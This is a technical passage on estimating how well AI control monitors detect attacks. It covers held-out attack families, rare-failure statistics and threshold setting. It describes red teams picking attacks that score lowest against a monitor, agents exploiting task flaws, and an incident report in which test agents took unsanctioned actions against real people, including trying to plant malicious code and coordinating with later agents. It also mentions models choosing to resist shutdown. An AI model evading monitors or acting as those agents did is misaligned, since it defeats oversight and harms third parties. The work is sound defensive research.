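Testing a monitor on the attacks used to develop it makes its detection rate look too high. Suppose an operator tries ten versions of the monitor's instructions and keeps the one that catches the most red-team attacks. If all ten versions have a true detection rate of 75%, and the test uses 300 independent attacks, the best version will appear to catch about 79%. If the 300 attacks provide only as much information as 19 independent ones, it will appear to catch about 90%. These figures assume that the ten versions make unrelated errors, but in practice they would miss some of the same attacks, which reduces the bias. The operator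 can still set the threshold from benign data alone, because the bias comes from choosing the instructions.

The Gemini study shows how large this bias could have been. Kramár and colleagues trained each probe 100 times from different random starting values and kept the run with the lowest error on the tuning data. For one design, this run had a weighted test error of 2.5%, while the run with the lowest test error had 1.9%. For another, the figures were 4.5% and 2.2%. If they had chosen the run by its test error and reported that same error, the second design's error would have appeared about half as large.

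*UniGuardian* (2025), which presents a detector for several kinds of attack on language models, plots detection and false-positive rates at different thresholds on its test data. It warns that these plots don't establish a threshold for deployment. To set one, it recommends using a separate set of representative benign prompts and an independent check of the false-positive rate.

In leave-one-family-out testing, the operator removes one family of attacks, trains the monitor and makes every other choice using the remaining families, then measures detection on the family left out. Repeating this for each of six families gives six results. Their average estimates how well the procedure works on a new family of the same general kind, and the lowest shows how badly it can fail. Close variants of one strategy have to be held out together, or the test will include attacks very similar to those used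 to build the monitor.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) applied the same idea to data sets. Its benchmark contained 105,000 prompts from 18 data sets, including jailbreaks, harmful requests, benign prompts and instructions planted in text that an AI agent reads. Fomin trained linear probes on the activations of four language models to separate malicious prompts from benign ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC was 0.996 under ordinary cross-validation, which mixes prompts from every data set into both training and testing. It fell to 0.912 when each data set in turn was left out of training. For the other models, the AUROC dropped by a similar amount or more, up to 16.5 percentage points.

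That drop could mean many more missed attacks at a low false-positive rate. If benign and attack scores were normally distributed with equal spread, a detector with an AUROC of 0.996 would catch 92% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%, while one with an AUROC of 0.912 would catch only 34%.

Much of the drop probably comes from the way researchers assemble benchmarks. Six of the data sets were entirely malicious and five entirely benign, so a probe could do well by recognising the source of a prompt. A separate classifier identified the source with up to 96.6% accuracy. But the drop remained when Fomin looked only at data sets that contained both kinds of prompt, and reweighting the samples and other standard remedies didn't eliminate it.

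In a leave-one-family-out test, a red team's attacks may share features unrelated to harm, such as file names or a template. A monitor that has learned those features will also recognise the family that was left out, so the test can overstate how well it detects new attacks. Fomin notes that an earlier study held out types of attack but trained and tested within the same data sets, which left this possibility open. An operator can reduce the risk by commissioning attacks from a second team and holding out all of them.

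Some researchers use held-out families to set the threshold. *Data-Efficient Unknown Attack Detection in IoT Networks Using Pretrained Language Models* (2026) treats each known class of attack in turn as unknown, finds the threshold with the best F1 score on that class and benign traffic, and averages these thresholds. The result handles unfamiliar attacks better than a threshold tuned on attacks the detector was trained on. But the average can work badly for some families. With the scores from *Reflex-Guard*, averaging thresholds of 0.25 for GCG and 0.03 for DrAttack gives 0.14, which would miss at least 60% of DrAttack prompts. Also, every class has been used to set the threshold, so none is left for an unbiased test.

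### Learning from related attacks

Statisticians have studied when a detector trained on attacks from one source can catch attacks from another. In *Tight Rates in Supervised Outlier Transfer Learning*, Kalan and Kpotufe (2023) show that two sources can differ greatly and still lead to the same best rule. This happens when the attack scores in both sources are benign scores shifted upwards, because the best rule is then a simple threshold, however large the shift. If red-team attacks had a mean score of 3 and real attacks had a mean of 1, the operator could still learn the right rule from the red-team attacks, but would estimate a detection rate of 75% when the true rate was 9%.

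When the two sources differ in spread as well, the best rules can differ too. Even if they agree, red-team attacks may contain little information about where the best boundary lies. Kalan and Kpotufe measure this with a transfer exponent, here written κ. For a detection rule h, let E_red(h) be how much more it misses of the red-team attacks than the rule that is best against them, and let E_real(h) be the corresponding increase for real attacks. The exponent is a number κ for which

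C · E_red(h) ≥ E_real(h)^κ

for some constant C and every rule h that roughly keeps to the false-positive limit. With a large κ, a rule can look nearly perfect on red-team attacks and do much worse on real ones.

In one of their examples, real attack scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, while red-team scores cover the same range but cluster towards 1. The best threshold for both is 0. If κ is 3, a threshold wrongly placed at 0.2 misses 20% of real attacks but only 0.2³ = 0.8% of red-team attacks. The red team would need a very large sample to notice the error, because so few of its attacks score below 0.2.

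Kalan and Kpotufe prove that, in the worst case, no learning method can bring the excess miss rate on real attacks below a constant multiple of

min{ Δ + (d/n_red)^(1/(2κ)), (d/n_real)^(1/2) },

where n_red and n_real are the numbers of red-team and real attacks and d measures the complexity of the rules under consideration. Δ limits how much more the best rule against red-team attacks misses of the real ones than the best rule against real attacks does. More red-team attacks shrink the second part of the sum but leave Δ unchanged. To halve that part, the red team needs four times as many attacks if κ is 1, and 64 times as many if κ is 3.

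A few real attacks can show whether red-team attacks are misleading. In *Transfer Neyman-Pearson Algorithm for Outlier Detection*, Kalan, Neugut and Kpotufe (2025) consider only rules that stay within the false-positive limit and perform nearly as well as possible on the real attacks. From these, they choose the rule that misses the fewest red-team attacks. They tested the method on rainfall and loan data, where the outliers were heavy rainfall and defaults. Adding related data, which play the role of red-team attacks, improved on using the target data alone when the related data were informative, and didn't worsen results when they weren't.

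This check would be weak for a monitor. With ten real attacks and a true detection rate of 75%, the measured rate has a standard error of 14 percentage points. The theory also assumes the real attacks are a random sample, but an operator mostly knows about attacks the monitor flagged, and the current threshold detects all of those whatever its true detection rate.

A control evaluation's benign tasks, like its attacks, may differ from those in deployment. *Neyman-Pearson Classification under Both Null and Alternative Distributions Shift* (Kalan, Neugut and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to this case, with a procedure that uses benign data from the target setting (here, deployment) to keep the false-positive rate there close to its limit. Operators usually have plenty of such data, so the shift in benign tasks is easier to handle than the shift in attacks. All these results concern how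 close a rule comes to the best possible one, so a rule with an excess miss rate of zero will still miss most real attacks if the best rule does.

### Is the red-team estimate too low or too high?

A strong red team may be harder to catch than real attackers. It often knows how the monitor works, sees the scores and discards attacks that score high. Suppose it writes ten versions of each attack and keeps the one with the lowest score. If the versions score independently with mean 3 and standard deviation 1, the monitor catches the one it keeps only when all ten exceed the threshold of 2.33, which happens 6% of the time. A real attacker who makes one attempt without seeing any scores is caught 75% of the time, and one who makes ten blind attempts will almost certainly set off the monitor at least once. The red team's 6% greatly underestimates the chance of detecting either of these attackers.

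This argument only works if the red team is at least as good as real attackers at finding low-scoring attacks. In the Gemini study, the selected probe detected 98% of published jailbreaks but only 58% of attacks rewritten as stories, so an operator who tested it only on published jailbreaks would have missed this weakness. Kramár and colleagues had first built a more complicated method that revised its attacks after feedback, but it did not do significantly better than a single rewrite. The effort put into red-teaming is therefore a poor guide to how hard its attacks are to detect. Fomin also cites research in which attacks tailored to the defence got past twelve recent defences that had looked sound in fixed tests.

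Red-team attacks may be easy to recognise for reasons that won't hold in deployment. In *Terminal Wrench* (2026), a language model scored records of AI agents that had exploited flaws in their tasks. At a 5% false-positive rate, it caught 82% of exploits when the records included the agents' reasoning and 44% when they contained only actions and results. If the red team's records include an explanation of what the attacker is doing and a real attacker's don't, the detection rate estimated from red-team attacks will be too high.

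Keeping only a red team's successful attacks can also mislead, because it leaves out failed attempts, which are still warnings that a monitor should catch. In *hacktrace*, detectors trained only on successful exploits were often worse than chance at ranking attempted exploits above honest work, with AUROCs between 0.13 and 0.65. Training on attempts raised the AUROCs to at least 0.96.

For a fixed collection of published attacks, the optimistic error seems more likely, because the monitor's designers can study the collection and attackers can switch to other attacks. A red team that sees the scores and has time to search for attacks may well give a pessimistic estimate for attackers who have neither advantage, but only if it has considered the strategies they will use. In a control evaluation, where a model plays the attacker, the measured detection rate may be higher than the real one if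 that model performs below its ability or is less capable than the deployed system.

A red-team attack that the monitor misses is stronger evidence about real attacks than one it catches. If a real attacker could carry out the missed attack, the monitor has a weakness whether or not the red team's other attacks are representative. A high detection rate applies only to attackers whose strategies, knowledge of the monitor and number of attempts are similar to the red team's. An operator who reports a 75% detection rate should also report what the red team could see, how many attempts it had, how many attack families it covered and the detection rate for each family.

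## What can a small evaluation say about a large deployment?

A control evaluation may contain only a few hundred attacks, because someone has to build each one and check that it would do harm. The system it tests may go on to do millions of tasks, but the measured detection rate can still apply. If the monitor catches 225 of 300 independent attacks, its detection rate is 75%, with a 95% interval of about 70% to 80%. As long as real attacks resemble the tested ones, that interval is equally valid whether there are a hundred real attacks or a million. At two attacks a day, the operator should expect the monitor to miss about 150 to 220 a year.

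A small test is much less informative about rare events. An operator who can't tolerate a single missed attack needs a miss rate close to zero, but a test with 300 attacks can't distinguish a miss rate of one in a thousand from one in a million. A monitor that misses one attack in a thousand would still catch all 300 attacks 74% of the time.

### The rule of three

If the monitor catches all n attacks in a test, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate p is the value at which the chance of that result falls to 5%:

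(1−p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation is called the rule of three because it relies on the natural logarithm of 0.05 being almost exactly −3. With 300 attacks, a single miss would raise the limit from 1% to 1.6%. The operator would then need to test 473 attacks in total, with no further misses, to bring the limit back to 1%.

Even with a miss rate below 1%, the chance of at least one miss grows with the number of attacks. For a miss rate p and N attacks, that chance is 1 − (1−p)^N. To keep it below 5% for 1,000 attacks, p must be at most 0.0051%, or about one in 19,500. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence takes about 58,000 test attacks without a miss. At any scale, the operator needs about 58 test attacks, all detected, for every attack expected in deployment.

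| Attacks in deployment | Chance of at least one miss, upper limit after 300 clean tests | Clean tests needed to bring the limit down to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 59 |
| 10 | 9.5% | 585 |
| 100 | 63% | 5,800 |
| 1,000 | 99.995% | 58,000 |

The size of the test depends on the number of attacks, not the number of tasks. At Axelsson's rate of two attacks in 100,000 tasks, 1,000 attacks would occur in 50 million tasks, which the system in the running example would take 500 days to process. If attacks were a hundred times as common, the same guarantee would cover only five days.

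These figures treat the test attacks as independent, but 58,000 attacks from six families might provide no more information than about 20 independent ones.

### Limits known from software testing

Engineers faced this problem when computers began to control aircraft. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system runs for ten billion hours on average before it fails, so the first failure would take over a million years on average in a test of one copy, and 114 years in a test of 10,000 copies.

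Developers usually fix a program after each failure, but the record of improvement may not replace much of the testing. Butler and Finelli fitted a line to the logarithm of one program's failure rate, which had dropped from 98% of inputs to 0.08% as its developers removed six faults. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required reliability after 23 fixes. But finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years of running time, because by then the program would hardly ever fail.

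Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, found similar diminishing returns in the test records of a command and control system. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure. After 130 failures, the ratio was 70. Testing finds the faults that cause frequent failures first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less. A fix can also introduce a new fault. An operator who repairs a monitor after each miss faces the same difficulty, and can apply the rule of three only to attacks tested since the last repair.

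Littlewood and Strigini also asked what a person should believe after a test without failures. If a program has run for a time t₀ without failing, and the observer had no prior opinion about its reliability, the probability that it will run for a further time t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

The program has only a 50% chance of running for the same length of time again without failing. The same calculation works for the monitor if we count attacks instead of hours. After 300 attacks without a miss, the monitor has a 50% chance of catching all of the next 300 and a 23% chance of catching all of the next 1,000. To raise the second figure to 95%, the operator would need about 19,000 tests without a miss. The rule of three requires 58,000 because it assumes the highest plausible miss rate, while this calculation averages over all plausible rates.

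Prior evidence can reduce the amount of testing needed only if it is strong. To reach 95% with only 300 tests, the operator would need prior evidence equivalent to about 18,700 clean attacks, so the evaluation would supply less than 2% of the total evidence. Littlewood and Strigini give a similar example, in which an observer who wants a median time to failure of a million hours but tests for only a thousand must practically believe in the million hours before testing starts. They doubt that a good development process could justify such a belief, since few methods have a long enough record of success.

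The choice of prior also matters for self-driving cars. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) compares ways to support a claim about deaths per mile. Classical statistics requires 275 million miles without a death, while a conservative Bayesian method requires 69 million. But if 43 deaths occur during testing, the Bayesian method needs 10 to 20 times as many miles as the other methods.

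Developers can also claim a very low failure rate by combining two systems. If each of two monitors misses 1% of attacks, and their misses are independent, both will miss the same attack once in 10,000. Confirming this joint rate directly would take about 30,000 attacks. Butler and Finelli warn against inferring it from a smaller test. In their example, two versions of a program each fail once in 100,000 hours, so independence would imply a joint failure once in ten billion hours. If joint failures actually happened once in ten million hours, a 100-year test would probably show none. They also cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would predict. Monitors seem likely to have the same problem, since an attack that resembles ordinary work may get a low score from both.

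An operator can now have a language model write attacks in bulk, so collecting 58,000 of them is no longer unrealistic. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), revisiting their earlier paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, noted that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. The doubts are then whether the test equipment works and whether the program that judges each result is right. For a monitor, the corresponding doubts are whether the generated attacks would do harm and whether they differ enough from each other. Littlewood and Strigini add that they never proposed a fixed numerical limit on what testing can establish, although others have often attributed one to them. The limit depends on the system and on how much evidence someone can feasibly collect.

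A monitor rarely has to be as reliable as an aircraft. Many operators would be satisfied with catching 95% of attacks, and a test on a few hundred varied attacks can support that claim. But Littlewood and Strigini require test inputs to be statistically representative of real use. Aircraft engineers can sample from recorded flights, while an operator with no record of real attacks has nothing comparable to sample from.

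### Ten runs out of 122

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, published a small evaluation of this kind in August 2026. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge for AI agents 122 times in a simulated network, using seven models. In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions. The most serious was an attempt to get malicious code into a public software project. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

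Ten out of 122 is 8.2%. The exact 95% interval would be 4.0% to 14.6% if the runs were independent and all had the same chance of such an action, but neither condition holds.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 21% | 10% to 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.1% to 15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | below 7% (one-sided) |

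The overall figure of 8.2% therefore depends on how many runs AISI gave each model. With Mythos 5 alone, it would have been about 21%. The runs also influenced each other. One agent left public messages that offered to collaborate and explained how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left. AISI traces most of the 19 actions to a single sustained line of activity by one agent. The nine Mythos 5 runs may amount to only a few independent events, and the true uncertainty is wider than the intervals in the table.

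Even a precise rate would describe only these test conditions. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. The public can't use the models in that configuration. In a number of runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond the intended task. This mistake probably raised the rate, though agents sometimes misbehaved even with the right instructions. AISI also hadn't told the agents to avoid targeting people online. All 122 runs were hard cyber challenges, which make up little of the work that most deployed systems do.

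The evaluation shows that capable agents can attack without anyone asking them to, but AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. No one should apply the 8.2% rate to the running example, where it would make 8,200 of the day's 100,000 tasks attacks, compared with two at Axelsson's rate. The finding still matters, because even if the behaviour were a thousand times rarer in ordinary use, there would be about eight attacks a day.

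One advantage of the small scale was that staff could review every run. After an alert about unusual data transfers from one system exposed the incident, they checked all 122 runs with automated scans and expert reading. They could therefore also count the misbehaviour that had raised no alert, which an operator who audits only flagged tasks would miss.

### Extending the tail of the scores

The rule of three uses only the number of misses. Scores contain more information, because they show how close each task came to the threshold. An operator might therefore fit a curve to the highest scores in a sample and extend it to scores that the sample is too small to contain. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, supplies a curve for this. For most common distributions, the amounts by which scores exceed a high level u approximately follow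 a generalised Pareto distribution:

P(score > u + y, given score > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

Here σ sets the scale and ξ the shape of the tail. As ξ approaches zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ), an exponential decline. A positive ξ gives a heavier tail, in which very high scores are more common, and a negative ξ implies that no score can exceed some maximum. If a share s of benign tasks scores above u, the threshold for a false-positive rate of α is

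t = u + (σ/ξ) · [(s/α)^ξ − 1].

The result depends heavily on ξ, which the highest few scores determine only roughly. The running example puts benign scores on a scale where they are exactly normal, but a real operator can check such a scale only as far as the calibration scores reach. Suppose the calibration set is so small that the operator knows little more than that 5% of benign tasks score above 1.645. A normal distribution fits this. So does a Student t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom, a bell curve with heavier tails, once we rescale it to have the same 5% point. The two curves give very different thresholds further out:

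| False-positive rate | Threshold, normal | Detection rate | Threshold, Student t | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.645 | 91% | 1.645 | 91% |
| 1% | 2.33 | 75% | 2.89 | 54% |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 46% | 5.54 | 0.6% |

The red-team attack scores have mean 3 and standard deviation 1 in every row. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the monitor catches nearly half of the attacks or almost none, depending only on the assumed shape of the benign tail. An operator who assumes normal scores when the true tail is the heavier one would set the threshold at 3.09 and send about 800 benign tasks a day to audit instead of the planned 100.

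With the 2,000 calibration tasks of the running example, the operator could tell these two curves apart, because about 2 tasks would score above 3.09 under the normal distribution and 16 under the other. Fitting the tail would then give a usable estimate. If the operator fits the formula to the 100 highest scores, which lie above 1.645, the best value of ξ is about −0.1 with a standard error of about 0.1, so the plausible range is roughly −0.3 to 0.1. With the average excess over 1.645 held fixed, the threshold for a 0.1% false-positive rate lies between 2.90 and 3.45. The true false-positive rate would be between 0.03% and 0.19%, and the detection rate between 33% and 54%.

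That is somewhat better than using the second-highest score as the threshold, which gives a 95% range of 0.01% to 0.28%. But the estimate gets worse quickly with further extrapolation. For a false-positive rate of 0.001%, or one benign flag a day, the same range of ξ gives thresholds from 3.3 to 6.7 and detection rates from 38% to 0.01%. Collecting more benign tasks is better where possible. There is no similar remedy for attacks, so tail fitting is more tempting there.

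### Forecasting rare behaviour from 900 queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of such forecasts on language models in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They wanted to predict whether a model that behaves well in a small evaluation will misbehave once users send it many more queries. A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so a query that gets a safe answer once may get a harmful one on the thousandth try. They call the chance that a query produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. Two queries that both got safe answers look the same in a count of failures, but their elicitation probabilities could be one in a hundred and one in a billion.

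To forecast the highest elicitation probability in a larger set of queries, they convert each probability p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

which increases with p. They then assume that the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ is a straight line in the tail:

log P(score > ψ) = aψ + b.

This is the exponential case of tail fitting, where ξ is zero. Jones and colleagues call it the Gumbel-tail method, after one of the three distributions that the maximum of a large sample can approach. They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the evaluation. The score that only one query in n exceeds is then −(log n + b)/a, and converting that score back to a probability gives the forecast.

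Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has one above one in 10,000. Under the straight-line assumption, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the logarithm of the probability by the same factor, here two thirds. The forecast elicitation probability is then about 0.2% for the worst of 10,000 queries and 1.7% for the worst of 100,000.

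For the main experiments, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries on each of 19 dangerous subjects. They calculated how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both were to give a specific harmful answer to each query. They then used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability in sets of 10,000 to 90,000, and compared each forecast with the actual maximum.

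When 900 queries were used to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all set sizes, 72% were that close, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. Some very large errors raised the average. With 1,000 queries and a target of 90,000, the average error was still 1.2 orders of magnitude, so if about 86% of those forecasts were within one order, the rest must have been off by more than two on average.

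The direction of the errors also matters, because a forecast that is too low gives false reassurance. The Gumbel-tail method, which fits a line to the ten highest scores, underestimated the risk in 34% of cases. Jones and colleagues also tried fitting a normal distribution to all the scores. That method underestimated the risk in 72% of cases, and its average error was 2.4 orders of magnitude.

The gap between the Gumbel-tail method and the normal fit was wider in forecasts of the share of queries that would exceed a given elicitation probability. These forecasts used only evaluations in which such queries were too rare to measure directly. As the evaluation grew from 100 to 1,000 queries, the Gumbel-tail method's average error fell from 0.84 to 0.76 orders of magnitude, while the normal fit's rose from 3.3 to 4.0. The normal fit presumably got worse because most of the additional queries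 came from the middle of the distribution, which made the curve match that region more closely.

Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer when each query gets a single attempt. Their forecasts from 1,000 queries were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.5 for the normal fit. The chance of at least one harmful answer can be high even if each query is unlikely to produce one, because many small probabilities add up.

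Two smaller experiments were closer to practical use. In one, the researchers sampled Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers repeatedly and searched them for a keyword, which counts harmful answers in any wording. When no query in the evaluation had an elicitation probability above 50% but one in the larger set did, the forecast predicted this correctly 75% of the time. In the other, they tested whether 100,000 different system prompts (standing instructions from a developer) would lead a model to choose answers such as resisting shutdown. The forecast's average error in the highest probability was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the normal fit. The questions were multiple-choice, so the answers may not predict what a model does when it can act freely.

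An operator could adapt the method to a monitor by estimating, for each red-team attack, the chance that the monitor would miss it on a repeat run. A monitor that caught all 300 attacks may have caught some of them only narrowly, and the operator could use the ten narrowest catches to estimate how soon a miss is likely. This could warn the operator earlier than the rule of three would, but it relies on the straight-line extrapolation being accurate.

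All of these forecasts assume that evaluation and deployment queries come from the same distribution. This was true in the experiments because the researchers drew both sets from one pool of generated queries. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real adversaries may change their queries in response to the model, and that users may find new uses for it. They also tested deployments at most a thousand times larger than the evaluation. They expect the method to extend to billions of queries but, as Butler and Finelli warned, a model that is accurate at measurable failure rates may be wrong at rates too low to measure.

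### What can break the straight line

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) describes two ways a straight-line forecast can fail. The tail may not stay straight all the way to the size of the deployment, and for normal, Pareto and several other distributions it doesn't. The evaluation may also lack the kinds of tasks that will score highest in deployment. Suppose one task in 10,000 is of an unusually dangerous kind. An evaluation of 900 tasks has a 9% chance of including one, while a deployment of 90,000 is almost certain to. The evaluator will therefore usually fit the line to ordinary tasks only, and the forecast may be far too low even though both sets of tasks come from the same distribution. The paper reports that on natural prompts, the highest deployment scores lay above the fitted line.

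This failure is probably more worrying for an operator than a curved tail. If a kind of attack is missing from the sample, the ten highest scores contain no information about it, so even a perfect fit is no evidence that the forecast is right.

### Making rare failures more frequent

Evaluators can also make the rare event more common in testing and then correct the estimate for that change, instead of extending a curve. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) first measured how much ordinary testing misses by giving 313 harmful requests to five models. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it always chose the most likely next word, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when they sampled 10,000 answers per request. For Phi-4, the figure rose from 1% to 27%.

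To estimate small probabilities without so many samples, they use importance sampling. They make an unsafe version of the model by shifting its internal activations towards harmful answers, and draw k answers from it. If the original model would produce answer x with probability p(x) and the unsafe version with probability q(x), the estimate is

(1/k) · Σ [p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)] · h(xᵢ),

where h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. An answer that the unsafe version produces a thousand times too often counts for only a thousandth, so the average is correct. Angell and colleagues needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling for the same estimates. They could measure a probability of about one in 10,000 with 500 samples, whereas 500 samples from the original model would usually contain no harmful answer at all.

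Importance sampling can go badly wrong if the unsafe version fails in different ways from the original. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this under-coverage. Suppose the original model fails in one way with probability 0.001% and in a second way with probability 0.009%, and the unsafe version almost never fails in the second way. Most estimates will then be near 0.001%, a tenth of the true figure. Very occasionally, the second failure will appear with an enormous weight and make the estimate far too high. The formula is still correct on average, but an evaluator who runs it once will probably underestimate the risk.

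In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model, not the unsafe version. Using the model's internal activations as a guide, they regularly shift sampling to partly written answers that seem to be heading towards the rare event. In their tests, this method was more efficient and reliable than direct sampling.

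These methods estimate how often a model fails on a given query, which is useful for judging how common attacks by the AI system itself might be. They don't estimate how often the monitor misses those attacks, and an estimate for one query may not apply to another. Angell and colleagues found that harmless-looking changes in wording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. They therefore apply extreme value theory to the estimates for many queries to forecast the average and worst risk on new ones. This again assumes that the new queries resemble the old ones.

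Evaluators can make test queries more like deployment queries by using real traffic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) has a new model continue conversations that users had with its predecessor, and uses the rate of misbehaviour to forecast the new model's rate in deployment. When the real rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecast got the direction right 92% of the time. In six of nine categories of forbidden content, the forecast rates were also closer to the real ones than rates estimated from deliberately difficult prompts.

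The paper also separates two sources of error. The first is the difference between the simulation and the live service, measured by having the new model continue its own conversations and comparing the result with its real rate of misbehaviour. The second is the use of old conversations, measured by comparing the new model's results on its own conversations with its results on its predecessor's. For a monitor, replaying stored tasks can show how a new version changes the false-positive rate but would reveal little about the miss rate, because the stored tasks contain so few known attacks.

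## How should the threshold be set when the attack scores remain uncertain?

Even after extensive red-teaming, the operator has to choose a threshold with only a rough idea of how real attacks will score. A "conservative" threshold, the natural choice under this uncertainty, can mean either a low one or a high one.

### Two meanings of "conservative"

Guarding against false alarms raises the threshold. For example, a safety margin that lowers the target false-positive rate from 1% to 0.65% cuts detection of the red-team attacks from 75% to about 70%.

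Guarding against missed attacks requires a lower threshold. Suppose the operator fears that real attacks have a mean score of 2 instead of 3, and still wants to catch 75% of them. The threshold has to drop to 1.33, which 9.2% of benign tasks exceed. Reviewers would have to read about 9,200 benign tasks a day, but they have time for only 1,000.

Lawyers disagree about a similar choice. Blackstone's maxim is that it is better for ten guilty men to go free than for one innocent man to be convicted. *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility*, an article on forensic evidence, interprets this as a statement about how much worse a false conviction is than a false acquittal. On that view, the best threshold also depends on how many of the suspects are guilty. The article contrasts this with the position of the legal scholar E.K. Cheng, who would convict as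 many guilty people as possible while keeping the risk of a false conviction acceptably low. Cheng's position has the same form as the Neyman-Pearson rule, and it suits an operator with a fixed audit budget.

An operator who can hire more reviewers needs to compare costs. If a share π of tasks are attacks and π is small, auditing a task with score s is worthwhile when

π · p₁(s)/p₀(s) > (cost of an audit) / (harm of a missed attack).

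At Axelsson's rate of two attacks in 100,000 tasks, a task that scores exactly 2.33 has about a one in 4,200 chance of being an attack, if attacks score like the red team's. If the damage from a missed attack equaled the cost of 50,000 audits, the threshold should be 1.5, which would send 6,700 benign tasks a day to audit. If attacks instead had a mean score of 2, the threshold should be 1.0, which would send 15,900 benign tasks a day to audit.

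### A bound from the distance between attacks

An operator might be willing to assume only that real attacks score somewhat like the red team's. Total variation distance makes "somewhat" precise. Fauß, Zoubir and Poor (2021), in *Minimax Robust Detection*, a survey of tests for uncertain distributions, define it as the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. Scoring above the threshold is one such event. If R is the distribution of red-team attacks, Q that of real attacks and d the distance between them, then

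Q(flag) ≥ R(flag) − d.

Normal distributions with means of 3 and 2 and a standard deviation of 1 are 0.38 apart, so detection is at least 75% − 38% = 37%. The true detection rate for a mean of 2 is almost exactly the same, because the two distributions differ most in the share of scores above 2.5, which is close to the threshold. Detection is also at least 37% for every other distribution within 0.38 of the red team's, including one in which 38% of attacks score zero.

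Covering so many possibilities lowers the detection rate an operator can guarantee. Since 38% of attacks could have scores that the monitor does not flag, no threshold can guarantee more than 62% detection unless it flags everything. An operator who assumes that attack scores only shift to a mean of 2 can guarantee 75% detection with a threshold of 1.33.

The operator can roughly estimate d by comparing existing attack sets. In the Gemini study, the selected probe caught 98% of published jailbreaks and 58% of attacks rewritten as stories at the same threshold, so the distance between the two sets' scores was at least 0.40. In the tests of jailbreak detectors, MTK caught 0.2% of one attack family and 75% of another on Llama-3, a distance of at least 0.75, which would reduce the floor in the running example to zero. Both distances exceed 0.38, so that value is not especially pessimistic. Small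 differences can arise by chance, since two sets of 300 independent attacks from the same source will typically differ by about seven percentage points at some threshold.

### Guarding against the worst attacks

Another approach is to base the threshold on the attack family that the monitor detects least often. If every real attack belongs to one of the tested families, the overall detection rate can't be lower than the rate for this family, whatever mix attackers use. With three families whose mean scores are 3, 2 and 1, the threshold of 2.33 guarantees a detection rate of at least 9%. To guarantee 75%, the operator would have to lower the threshold to 0.33 and audit 37,200 benign tasks a day.

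This set of attacks is easy to justify because the red team has shown that each family exists, but it offers no protection against a family that nobody has tried. The lowest measured rate is also somewhat too low in a small test. If the monitor catches 75% of each of six families and the red team writes 50 independent attacks per family, the worst family will have a measured rate of about 67%.

The operator can allow for unknown attack families with a contamination model, a tool from robust statistics, which studies methods that tolerate departures from their assumptions. The operator assumes that a share 1 − ε of real attacks score like the red team's and that the remaining ε can have any scores. If the threshold catches at least 75% of attacks that score like the red team's, it catches at least (1 − ε) · 75% of all real attacks. If up to a fifth of attacks could be unfamiliar, that lower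 bound is 60%.

Huber (1965), in *A Robust Version of the Probability Ratio Test*, found the best worst-case test for sets of this kind. As Fauß and colleagues explain, the method is to find the least favourable distributions, the pair of benign and attack distributions that a test would confuse most often. The best test for that pair is then the best worst-case test for the whole set. In the running example, the operator knows the benign distribution well, so only the attacks are uncertain. Their least favourable density is

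q₁(s) = max{ c · p₀(s), (1 − ε) · p₁(s) },

where the constant c makes the total probability equal to 1. For ε = 0.2, c is 0.26. Above a score of 1.12, the worst-case attacks follow the red team's curve at four fifths of its height. Below 1.12, they follow the benign curve at about a quarter of its height. The unfamiliar attacks therefore score much like ordinary work. Fauß and colleagues observe the same pattern in their own examples, where the most damaging outliers are values that look typical of the wrong hypothesis, and extreme values do less harm.

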